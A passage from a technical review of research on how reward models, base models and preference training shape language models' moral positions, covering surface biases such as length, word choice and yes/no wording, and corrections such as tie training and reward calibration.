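With one-word answers, length and layout hardly matter. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply. Word frequency, another surface feature, still affected the scores, and most models scored common words higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, but this did not fully explain the effect. After the team controlled for how positive each word was, five of the ten models still significantly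 preferred common words, as did eight when the question asked for the worst thing.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* applies the method to lists of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 versions of the question about the greatest or best thing, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was moderate on average but visible among the highest-scoring answers. The top ten for Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

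A preference for common words is a poor explanation for this difference. Both families scored the same words, and the pattern reversed in 27 other prompts that asked for the worst thing. A reward model that scored words higher for being common would rank them high on those prompts too.

Some of the other value words failed this check. The Llama-based models ranked words for authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, both as the greatest thing and as the worst. The Gemma-based models ranked words for loyalty and sanctity higher in both cases. If one family of reward models ranks a word higher than another family does in answer to opposite questions, it may be scoring the word itself highly, regardless of the value the word stands for.

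### The base model as a rival explanation

A reward model's preference for agency or communion could come from its base model, the language model it starts from, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text. To test this, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves give to the same words. It found the same split in both the instruction-following versions and the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

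They also turned the difference between two language models into a reward, using the same log ratio of probabilities as DPO. In practice, the raw ratio can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so the team weighted it by the average probability:

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. When they compared two small models this way on the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

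Comparisons of existing reward models can't show where a preference comes from, because the models differ in training data and methods as well as in base model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models with the same base gave more similar rankings, but most of that effect disappeared once they accounted for position on the RewardBench leaderboard. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, by contrast, found that reward models with higher benchmark scores avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but that this association disappeared among models from the same base family.

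The controlled training runs are therefore the most important evidence. The team trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma, using the same settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap between the two models' preferences for agency and communion was widest at the start and narrowed during roughly the first third of training, but it did not close. In further runs on a different dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap substantially. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with Llama persisted even with the most data they tried. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, but their training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

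These runs suggest an alternative to biased preference labels as an explanation for reward models' moral preferences. Both reward models learned from the same labels, so no feature of the labels, including a preference for length, can by itself explain why one favours freedom and the other love. Preference pairs affect a score only where they bear on the question. Many thousands of comparisons between answers about cooking or code may contain little information about the relative worth of freedom and love, which would leave the base model's initial preferences largely unchanged.

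The runs explain a difference between reward models, but biased labels in the preference data could still explain what the models have in common. The developers had also already given the starting models instruction training, which usually includes preference training, so the runs alone don't isolate the effect of learning to predict text. The evidence for that effect comes from the probabilities in the earlier versions of the models.

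The two explanations can also work together. In Fein and colleagues' padding test, Skywork's Qwen-based reward model lost more accuracy than its Llama-based model of the same size. If the two had the same training data, the base model may affect how heavily a reward model weights a surface feature.

It is also unclear whether the reward models inherit a value from their base models or only a preference for certain words. A base model might give "Freedom" a high probability as a one-word reply without favouring freedom in a realistic dilemma. The evidence from longer answers is still preliminary.

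The left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found after training on facts may come partly from the base model. All twelve combinations started from Pythia, and a lean already present in Pythia could have remained after training on any of the four datasets. Repeating the experiment with a different base model would test this. The secular lean in *EVALUESTEER* is harder to trace because it appeared in systems from several model families. They could have acquired it from similar pretraining text, similar preference data, or both.

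## Surface features in the moral positions that trained models state

Biased preference data can change a model's stated moral positions only if preference training changes those positions at all. *Value Drifts* provides the most detailed evidence and reports that ordinary preference training changes them very little. The paper's figures show more change than this summary suggests, though some of it may be a change in style rather than position.

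### Ordinary preference training

The team started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They first trained each model to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The examples came either from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, or from Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks.

They then ran preference training on two standard sets of pairs, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dialogue data, using three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains the policy against a reward model. DPO trains it directly on the pairs, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token.

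The team measured positions with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. One question was whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and found 92% agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

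Supervised fine-tuning had large effects. On immigration, fine-tuning the small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both times the model moved towards the majority stance in its training data, as 72% of the WildChat conversations sampled on these topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

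The next table shows how preference training on UltraFeedback then changed the shares of supportive, neutral and opposing answers. Each cell gives the changes in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate action | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

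The team calls these changes minimal. That is fair for some cells, but a 27-point rise in support for climate action is not small compared with the 38-point shift from fine-tuning. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases.

A model can give fewer neutral answers without changing its opinions. GPT-4o's neutral category includes refusals as well as balanced answers, and in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals. A model trained to imitate WildChat probably refuses often. If preference training then teaches it to answer instead of declining, it will seem to have acquired opinions. A reward for confident tone could have the same effect by discouraging balanced answers.

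The team stopped each answer at 256 tokens, which may also have contributed to the shifts towards support. If an answer gives the case in favour first, the limit could cut off the case against and make the answer look supportive. Preference training usually lengthens answers, so this would happen more often after training. However, length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SimPO produced the largest shifts even though its per-token average removes some of the incentive to write more.

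### Preference pairs that differ in position

The team attributes the small changes to the fact that standard preference pairs rarely contrast different positions. They estimated the stance of the answers in both datasets and found that the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance. The answers differed mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style. The ordinary runs therefore roughly test how a model's positions change when the training signal is mostly about style.

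To test a stronger signal, the team had a large Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answer as chosen in one set of runs and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how many percentage points the small Llama model, already tuned on WildChat, moved towards the position of the chosen answers.

| Topic | PPO, support / oppose | DPO, support / oppose | SimPO, support / oppose |
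|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 / +1 | +84 / +90 | +43 / 0 |
| Climate action | +5 / +4 | +44 / +57 | +24 / +2 |
| Immigration | 0 / +8 | +53 / +46 | +15 / +2 |
| Death penalty | 0 / +14 | +30 / +81 | −1 / −1 |

DPO can evidently overturn the positions that fine-tuning established. The team attributes the differences between algorithms to their objectives. For example, PPO penalises any drift from the reference model, and SimPO stops increasing the chosen answer's lead once it reaches a set margin. But the team trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two, which could account for much of the gap. PPO can also shift positions. With a different starting model, it raised opposition to progressive economic policy by 54 points, compared with 31 for DPO.

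These runs don't separate position from style. If supportive and opposing answers differ in style, reversing the labels also reverses which style is preferred. In one published example about fighting climate change, the supportive answer lists strategies, while the opposing one is a cautious paragraph about economic costs. A model could earn part of its reward by learning to write lists. Style alone seems very unlikely to have produced a 90-point swing, but the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

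### Inaction and the answer "no"

Some answering habits look like moral positions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave language models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When the greater good conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed inaction over action, and this preference for inaction, known as omission bias, was stronger in the models than in people.

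A preference for inaction could be a real moral position, since many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Cheung and colleagues also found a bias that is harder to defend, which is that most models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. People did not show this bias, and in the preprint GPT-4o was the exception among the models. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", giving opposite advice about the same decision.

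Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning, and concluded that both biases probably come from chatbot fine-tuning. This is consistent with *Value Drifts*, because chatbot fine-tuning usually includes both imitation of example answers and preference training. A model trained to imitate cautious examples, such as the refusals in WildChat, could learn to favour inaction before preference training begins. The comparison is therefore evidence against pretraining as the source of the biases, but it does not show that preference data cause them.

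### Length and endorsement in open answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether opposite moral positions differ in length, which the argument about length bias assumes. They examined 14,375 open answers from eight language models to moral disputes from Reddit. Where the poster had been judged at fault, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than answers that did not. When the team asked the models separately for a binary verdict, they found no reliable link between the verdict and length.

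At roughly four characters per token, the gap is about 30 tokens. The hypothetical example of the comforting lie used a gap of the same size, so that part was realistic, but its reward per token is invented.

Answers that disagree with a poster who was at fault tend to be longer, so a reward for length would favour them and make a model look less sycophantic. A length penalty should have the opposite effect, although Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in sycophancy when they trained a policy with one.

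The result suggests that open answers can be an unreliable measure of a model's moral positions. If one model sides with such posters more often than another but also writes much shorter answers, the difference might reflect a greater willingness to excuse bad behaviour, or it might only reflect answer length. A word limit in the prompt could create the same ambiguity within a single model.

The binary verdicts suggest that the link has more to do with how models write open answers, or how a judge classifies them, than with what the models decide about the case. For example, a model that would vote against the poster might still write a short, sympathetic reply that leaves out the criticism, which a judge would probably record as an endorsement. In a longer reply, the same model might include the criticism. Other explanations are possible, and the lack of a reliable link in the binary verdicts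 doesn't prove that there is none.

The measurement does not show that training caused the link. People also tend to use more words when telling someone they were wrong, and a base model could learn this from ordinary text. To attribute the link to preference training, a researcher would have to measure it in the same model before and after that training, ideally with pairs in which length had different relationships to the label.

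### Short decisions and long arguments

Nair and Wang found a weak correlation between values inferred from short decisions and values inferred from ordered arguments. Length is one possible cause of this result, but there are others.

One study tested base and tuned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the short-answer test, each model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Every action came with a list of values. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The values listed for disclosure include honesty and courage, and those for silence include privacy and independence.

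Nair and Wang turned these choices into a ranking of 301 values using TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. It treats each dilemma as a match between two teams of values. The values on the chosen side gain points and those on the other side lose them. Over many dilemmas, the algorithm estimates how much each value contributed to its team's wins.

The long answers were the ordered lists of 5, 10 or 20 arguments. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. For each value, Nair and Wang averaged the position where it first appeared, across all the answers that mentioned it.

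The correlation between the two rankings was very weak in the base models, and tuning strengthened it modestly. The inconsistency was already there after pretraining, so preference data are unlikely to be its source and may even have reduced it. Mistral, the only model whose developers had tuned it without preference training, remained among the least consistent, but one model is not enough evidence to settle the question.

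Noise may explain part of the weak correlation. Nair and Wang drew ten long answers to each question and compared the rankings from different draws. The OLMo model's rankings agreed poorly with each other, so they were unlikely to agree well with any other ranking. Unreliability in two measurements multiplies their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the short answers had a reliability of 0.8 and the long ones 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as about 0.38.

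A short answer reveals values indirectly, through a decision, while the long answers respond to an explicit request to put preferred values first. The two could therefore differ even without a length bias, just as a person might rank honesty first in an essay and then tell a white lie. The shift in rankings between shorter and longer lists of arguments is cleaner evidence of a length effect, because the instruction stays the same. Those rankings were also less consistent for broad social questions, such as those about crime and automation, than for everyday dilemmas.

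The amount of detail in an argument can be a misleading sign of how highly a model ranks the value it is defending. Nair and Wang had GPT-4o rate how specific each argument was, based on the number of steps from its most general claim to its most detailed point. Arguments for values that a model ranked lower tended to be more specific. For instance, the Qwen model ranked respect and trust well above avoiding conflict. When it argued for avoiding conflict, it sometimes added counterarguments based on respect and trust, which made the argument more detailed.

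A researcher who took detail as a sign of commitment would therefore tend to rank the values in the wrong order. This pattern became stronger after tuning in most of the models, so later training may contribute to it. The study doesn't show whether preference pairs in particular caused it.

### Four components of a yes-or-no answer

Even one-word answers, which have no room for padding or layout, have surface features. When a model answers "yes", it may be endorsing a course of action, or it may favour the word itself, the option printed first, or affirming something. Huang separated these possibilities in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 established dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

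Each dilemma has one course of action that breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and one that follows the rule. Huang first estimated each model's stance without asking yes-or-no questions. The models rated both courses on scales that varied in range, direction and wording, and the stance is the difference between the two average ratings. It runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when the model favours the greater good.

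Huang then asked matched questions such as whether the model approves of the course or opposes it. "Yes" to the first should go with "no" to the second. Let d be the rate at which a model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" endorses it, minus the rate when "no" does. For a consistent model, d is zero. Printing the options in both orders gives two values, d₁ with "yes" first and d₂ with "no" first, which separate two of the components:

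word = ½(d₁ + d₂), position = ½(d₁ − d₂).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning endorsed the greater-good course far less often when doing so required a "yes" (d₁ = −0.91). Its d₂ was −0.49, which gives a word component of −0.70 and a position component of −0.21. Most of this apparent caution was a bias against the word "yes", and the rest was a bias toward whichever option came last.

The fourth component is a preference for affirming, whatever words or labels the question uses. To measure it, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. A model with this preference tends to say that it approves of a course of action when asked whether it approves, and that it opposes the same course when asked whether it opposes it.

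| Model, without extended reasoning | Apparent bias (d₁) | Word | Position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The Claude estimates are based on fewer readable answers than Huang planned, but the contrast with GPT-5.6 Luna is large. Luna would rank among the best models on an ordinary test that flips the question, although it has the strongest preference for affirming. Changing the labels to numbers or symbols did not remove that preference.

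Extended reasoning reduced some of these biases. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias moved 0.70 towards zero, and Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the word in place.

These biases have most influence where a model is nearly undecided. Huang describes the probability of endorsing the greater-good course under the two versions of a question as

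σ((stance ± m) / s),

where m is the model's susceptibility to the wording and s measures how gradually its answers change as its stance changes. With invented values of 0.2 for both m and s, a model with a stance of 0 endorses the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. At a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. A test made up of easy cases would miss the bias almost entirely, as it would miss the length bias in the comforting lie example.

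The wording of the question triggers these effects, but different models react differently to the same question, so some part of training must explain the difference. Huang studied only the models' answers and did not trace the biases to a stage of training. Cheung and colleagues' comparison suggests that fine-tuning is responsible, although not all chat models share the tendency to say "no" that they found, since Luna favours affirmation. No experiment has yet linked either tendency to a skew in preference pairs.

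The underlying positions could still be recovered by averaging over both versions of a question, as counterbalanced designs do. The averaged stances agreed with the rating-based ones as closely as the free-text decisions did, and 97.5% of the free-text decisions committed to one of the two courses. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Nair and Wang's result, because a model can take a stable position on assisted dying without having a stable ranking of compassion and autonomy. Huang compared positions on the same dilemmas in recent, much more capable models, whereas Nair and Wang compared rankings of hundreds of abstract values in small ones.

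### Moral and grammatical judgments

Bad writing could also affect a model's moral ratings if the model confuses the quality of the writing with the morality of the action. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya tested this in *Value Entanglement* (2026) with 17 descriptions of actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People rated the 68 sentences for morality and grammaticality on scales from −10 to 10, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Language models then rated the same sentences, and the table shows how their ratings correlated with the human ones.

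| Model | Moral ratings and human moral ratings | Moral ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

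Grammatical errors had practically no effect on the moral ratings, but in many models the morality of an action affected the grammar ratings. Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence that contained a small mistake but described paying for clean water in poor villages. Most of the open-weight models that Cho and colleagues tested showed some confusion between morality and grammar, while recent closed models showed little or none.

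This is mostly good news for measuring moral positions, because poor grammar does not seem to make an action look worse. But the test used single sentences and did not vary length or confidence, so its result doesn't extend to the surface features that matter most in preference data.

The reverse effect, in which the morality of a text changes the rating of its grammar, could undermine attempts to control style. Researchers often ask a language model to judge whether two texts are equally well written before they compare the values in them. If the model gives a text a lower grammar rating because it describes something immoral, texts that it rates as equal will differ in quality. GPT-3.5, which wrote Fulay and colleagues' pairs of political statements, showed the strongest confusion between morality and grammar of any chat model in the study. That doesn't show that its pairs were badly matched,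 since writing a sentence is a different task from rating one.

Cho and colleagues examined the internal activations of three open models in both their base and tuned versions. In every case, the direction that separated good actions from bad ones overlapped with the direction that separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Because the base versions also show this overlap, preference data are not needed to explain the confusion between moral and grammatical goodness. The team suggests that pretraining creates the overlap because people use the word "good" for both deeds and sentences, and suspects that later training reinforces it.

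The overlap also affects the models' behaviour. When the team reversed the moral direction inside the models as they rated grammar, the grammar ratings moved closer to the human ones. Qwen 2.5 7B also rated objects as less valuable when they appeared in a description of a harmful act, and the same intervention made its price ratings more accurate.

### Irrelevant text in the question

Text unrelated to the case can also shift moral judgments. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and described things such as a picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. The team removed any story that could reasonably excuse someone's behaviour, such as one about a relative's death.

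In one test, GPT-4.1 and three small open models had to call everyday situations good, acceptable or wrong. Adding a story shifted the probability of a verdict by between 6 and 48 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of story. The effects were largest in Gemma 3 4B, where unpleasant stories raised the probability of "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story. The increase was 53 points compared with a neutral story, so the story's emotional content clearly mattered in that model.

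In another test, the models chose between an action that followed common moral rules and one that broke them. Unpleasant stories lowered a small Llama model's probability of choosing the rule-following action by 30 points compared with no story. But they lowered no model's probability by more than 9 points compared with a neutral story. Most of the Llama model's drop therefore came from adding irrelevant text, whatever its mood.

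The changes to the question are the immediate cause of these shifts, since the team changed nothing else. The study does not show why some models are more easily distracted than others. A researcher who uses only one version of each question may be unable to tell a training bias from a distracting prompt, because both change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the case.

The effects were less predictable in longer cases. On Reddit posts, which already contain plenty of incidental detail, irrelevant stories shifted the probability of a verdict by up to 28 percentage points. The direction varied from model to model, so a researcher could not correct for the shift by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

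## Corrections to preference data, reward models and training objectives

Preference training is only one source of the biases in models' moral positions, so correcting it cannot remove them all. To reduce the biases it adds, developers can change the preference pairs, the reward model that learns from them, or the objective that trains the policy. Some of these corrections require developers to name the biased feature in advance, which is easy for length but harder for features few people would anticipate, such as a preference for three spaces between words.

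### Adding ties to the preference data

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in surface features. Developers label each tie at random, or include it twice with opposite labels, and leave the training loss unchanged.

Suppose a model scores the longer answer in a tie m points above the shorter one. If the data contain both labels, the average loss is

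−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

The average loss over the two opposite labels for a tie is 0.69 when the longer answer's lead, m, is 0, 0.81 when m is 1 and 1.13 when m is 2. At a lead of 1, the label favouring the longer answer pushes the lead up with a strength of 0.27, while the opposite label pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. Training on ties therefore shrinks the lead towards zero.

In the log-linear model, the lead on a tie is β · θ_s · Δs, where Δs is the difference in length. The quality weight θ_c does not appear because the two answers are equally good, so training on ties does not change it. Ordinary pairs are still needed to teach the model to prefer better answers.

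How far the weight on length falls depends on the share of ties, t. Under some simplifying assumptions, tie training multiplies the weight by at most

(1 − t)v / [(1 − t)v + tu],

where v is the average squared difference in length in ordinary pairs and u is the same average in ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and u is five times v, the weight falls to about a third of its former size.

In case (c) from the analysis of preference training, annotators care only about quality but the model measures quality with error. With the same settings, the weight on length falls from 0.11 to 0.04. The weight on quality falls slightly, from 0.17 to 0.16, because measurement error makes equally good answers look unequal. Ties therefore leave the quality weight unchanged only if the model measures quality accurately. The table shows how often the model would score the truly better answer higher.

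| | Length predicts quality as in training | Length unrelated to quality | Relationship reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 77% | 72% | 67% |
| With 30% ties | 76% | 75% | 73% |

The model becomes slightly less accurate on pairs like those in its training data, where length helped predict the preferred response, but gains more accuracy on pairs where length is misleading. The gain was larger in Moya and colleagues' neural network experiment, where accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the training pairs.

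### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on a language model by using DPO to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs of invented hotel descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the size of the lobby, did not affect quality but had a 0.99 correlation with it in the training data.

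The team built ties from hotels of nearly equal quality. In the high-contrast version, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best possible irrelevant details and the other got the worst. In the low-contrast version, the irrelevant details tracked quality, so they differed little between the two hotels. Adding about 2,100 ties brought ties to 30% of the enlarged dataset. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test pairs of each kind.

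| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two tie-trained models saw the same amount of data, which was more than the first model saw. Contrast therefore accounts for about 10 points of the gain when the correlation is reversed, but only 1 point when it is absent, so most of the gain in the second case has another cause. Moya and colleagues suggest that random labels and small differences in quality act as a weak general restraint on the weights.

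The model trained on high-contrast ties did better with reversed details than with unrelated ones, probably because reversed details still follow quality closely. A small weight on them shrinks the better hotel's lead without overturning it, while unrelated details add random errors to close comparisons.

In a separate series of runs, making just 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11 points, about half the gain from making 50% of them ties. But ties did not remove every bias. In the reversed test, the model trained on high-contrast ties was right 81% of the time when the better hotel came first and 93% when it came second, although the random labels did not favour either position.

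### Finding answers that are equally good

Unlike the hotels, moral advice has no formula for quality, so whoever selects the ties has to judge which answers are equally good, and may share the annotators' preference for long answers.

Moya and colleagues reply that near-ties are enough, as long as the answers differ much more in surface features than in quality. In a linear simulation, ties with a quality variance of 0.1 and a spurious variance of 5 still greatly reduced the weights on spurious features. They also argue that picking the better of two nearly equal answers is riskier than calling them a tie, because a surface feature could easily sway the choice. They concede that ties cannot improve on the most careful judgment available and can only reduce a model's reliance on features that would fool a hastier judge.

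If the careful judge treats each extra unit of length as worth k units of quality, then when it calls two answers equal, an answer that is one unit longer is really k units worse. The model's lead for the longer answer is then β(θ_s − kθ_c). Tie training pushes this lead towards zero, so θ_s moves towards kθ_c. The model ends up with the judge's bias, and if it previously relied on length less than the judge does, tie training increases its length bias.

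For moral questions, choosing which pairs of responses to label as ties also means deciding what counts as style. Labelling a long and a short condemnation of a comforting lie as a tie treats length as style. Labelling a condemnation and a defence as a tie because they seem equally well argued treats the verdict as style too, and training on many such pairs would push a model towards indifference about whether the lie was wrong.

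In principle, tie training works on features that nobody has named, if the tied answers differ in them. This advantage remains untested, because the spurious features were known in Moya and colleagues' experiments on ties. When a developer has no candidate features, they suggest building tie-like pairs from answers to different prompts. RRM, a related method for reward models, also adds neutral pairs but gives them soft labels instead of random ones.

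### Choosing ties and reweighting pairs

A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary pairs and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They keep the ties with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores, then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. If the spurious differences are normally distributed in a suitable way, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to

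m · tanh(m/2).

A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5.

On a similar hotel task, 500 ties selected this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties drawn at random. In a second task, the safer answer was always preferred, and it usually had more emojis than the other answer in training but fewer in the test. Selected ties gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ties. The advantage narrows as the selection approaches the whole pool, so the main benefit is that training takes less compute. A rule that needed more computation, because it also estimated how each tie would shift the trained model, did no better than selecting by the gap on the hotel task and did worse on the emoji task.

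The method could backfire on natural data. The team made each tie by editing the surface details of a single answer, which barely changed its quality. In natural data, a large gap might instead mean that two supposedly tied answers were never equally good, so choosing the largest gaps would select the mislabelled ties.

Another approach keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* applies this to a reward model that the team trained from Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 pairs. They first sampled slightly altered copies of the trained model. If copies with a high loss on one training pair also tend to have a high loss on a set of test pairs, giving that training pair more weight should lower the test loss. The susceptibility of test set i to training pair j measures this effect:

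χ_ij = −Cov(loss on test set i, loss on pair j − average training loss).

The team then chose target changes for the losses on the three settings of RM-Bench: an increase of 2 on easy pairs, a decrease of 1 on normal pairs and a decrease of 2 on hard pairs. These numbers fix only the relative sizes of the changes. The weight on pair j is

ρ_j = 1 + k(χ⁺ · target)_j.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest weight adjustment that should produce the target changes, and k sets the overall strength. The team swapped the labels on the pairs that received negative weights, about 5% of the total.

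After retraining with these weights, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The target required this trade-off. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

The correction also lowered the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, from 96% to 52% in the easy setting. The team traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer had beaten a short refusal. The reweighting had reduced the influence of these pairs or reversed their labels. Resetting their weights to 1 shrank the drop from 44 percentage points to 13. The style correction had thus changed how the reward model ranked refusals, which a researcher measuring values could easily mistake for a change in moral caution.

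Setting separate targets for five subject areas nearly eliminated this side effect. The gain on hard pairs was then 10.2 points, and the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The first set of weights also added 16.0 points on hard pairs for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but only 2.8 for a Llama model.

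Reweighting requires a benchmark that exposes the bias, but the developer does not have to name the biased feature. The team used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure success, so RewardBench 2 is the better check. It is still not fully independent, because the team consulted it when choosing the targets.

### Calibrating a reward model's scores

Developers can also correct scores after training the reward model. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They plot the scores of many answers against length and fit a smooth curve. At each point the curve follows answers of similar length, with less weight on outliers. If f(n) is the curve's value at length n, the corrected lead of answer A over answer B is

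[r(A) − r(B)] − [f(length of A) − f(length of B)].

Suppose A has 1,500 characters and scores 3.0, while B has 500 characters and scores 2.1. If the curve gives 2.4 at A's length and 1.2 at B's, length alone predicts a lead of 1.2 for A. The actual lead is only 0.9, so B leads by 0.3 after correction.

The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average. If they are better, calibration, like length matching, removes credit for real quality. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, but one cannot tell from the scores alone how much to subtract.

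Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss was 1.0. A fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Calibration also cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. This correlation is pooled, so it doesn't show how well calibration works among answers to the same prompt. Independent re-tests have examined that question.

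The team then trained policies on the corrected scores. A reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The table gives win rates adjusted for length, with the average length in characters in brackets.

| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
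| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

The fixed penalty produced most of the benefit in three of the four cases. Training lowered the policies' scores on eight standard benchmarks, but both corrections made the drop smaller. For the case in the last row, the benchmark average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original scores and to 58.3 with calibration.

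Calibration has a clearer advantage over the fixed penalty when reward models score on different scales. The penalty did not change one reward model's sensitivity to instructions to write more or less, but calibration cut it by more than two-thirds. Calibrating 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. The developer must specify the feature to correct for and be able to measure it. Calibrating for headings, lists and bold text instead of length raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.9 points.

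### Training the reward model differently

Some methods change how the reward model learns. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested six reward models by replacing the right prompts with random ones. The models chose the preferred answer 56% to 64% of the time in both cases, and 85% to 90% of their choices stayed the same. Some of this could reflect general quality that is visible without the prompt, but always picking the longer answer would have been right 60% of the time.

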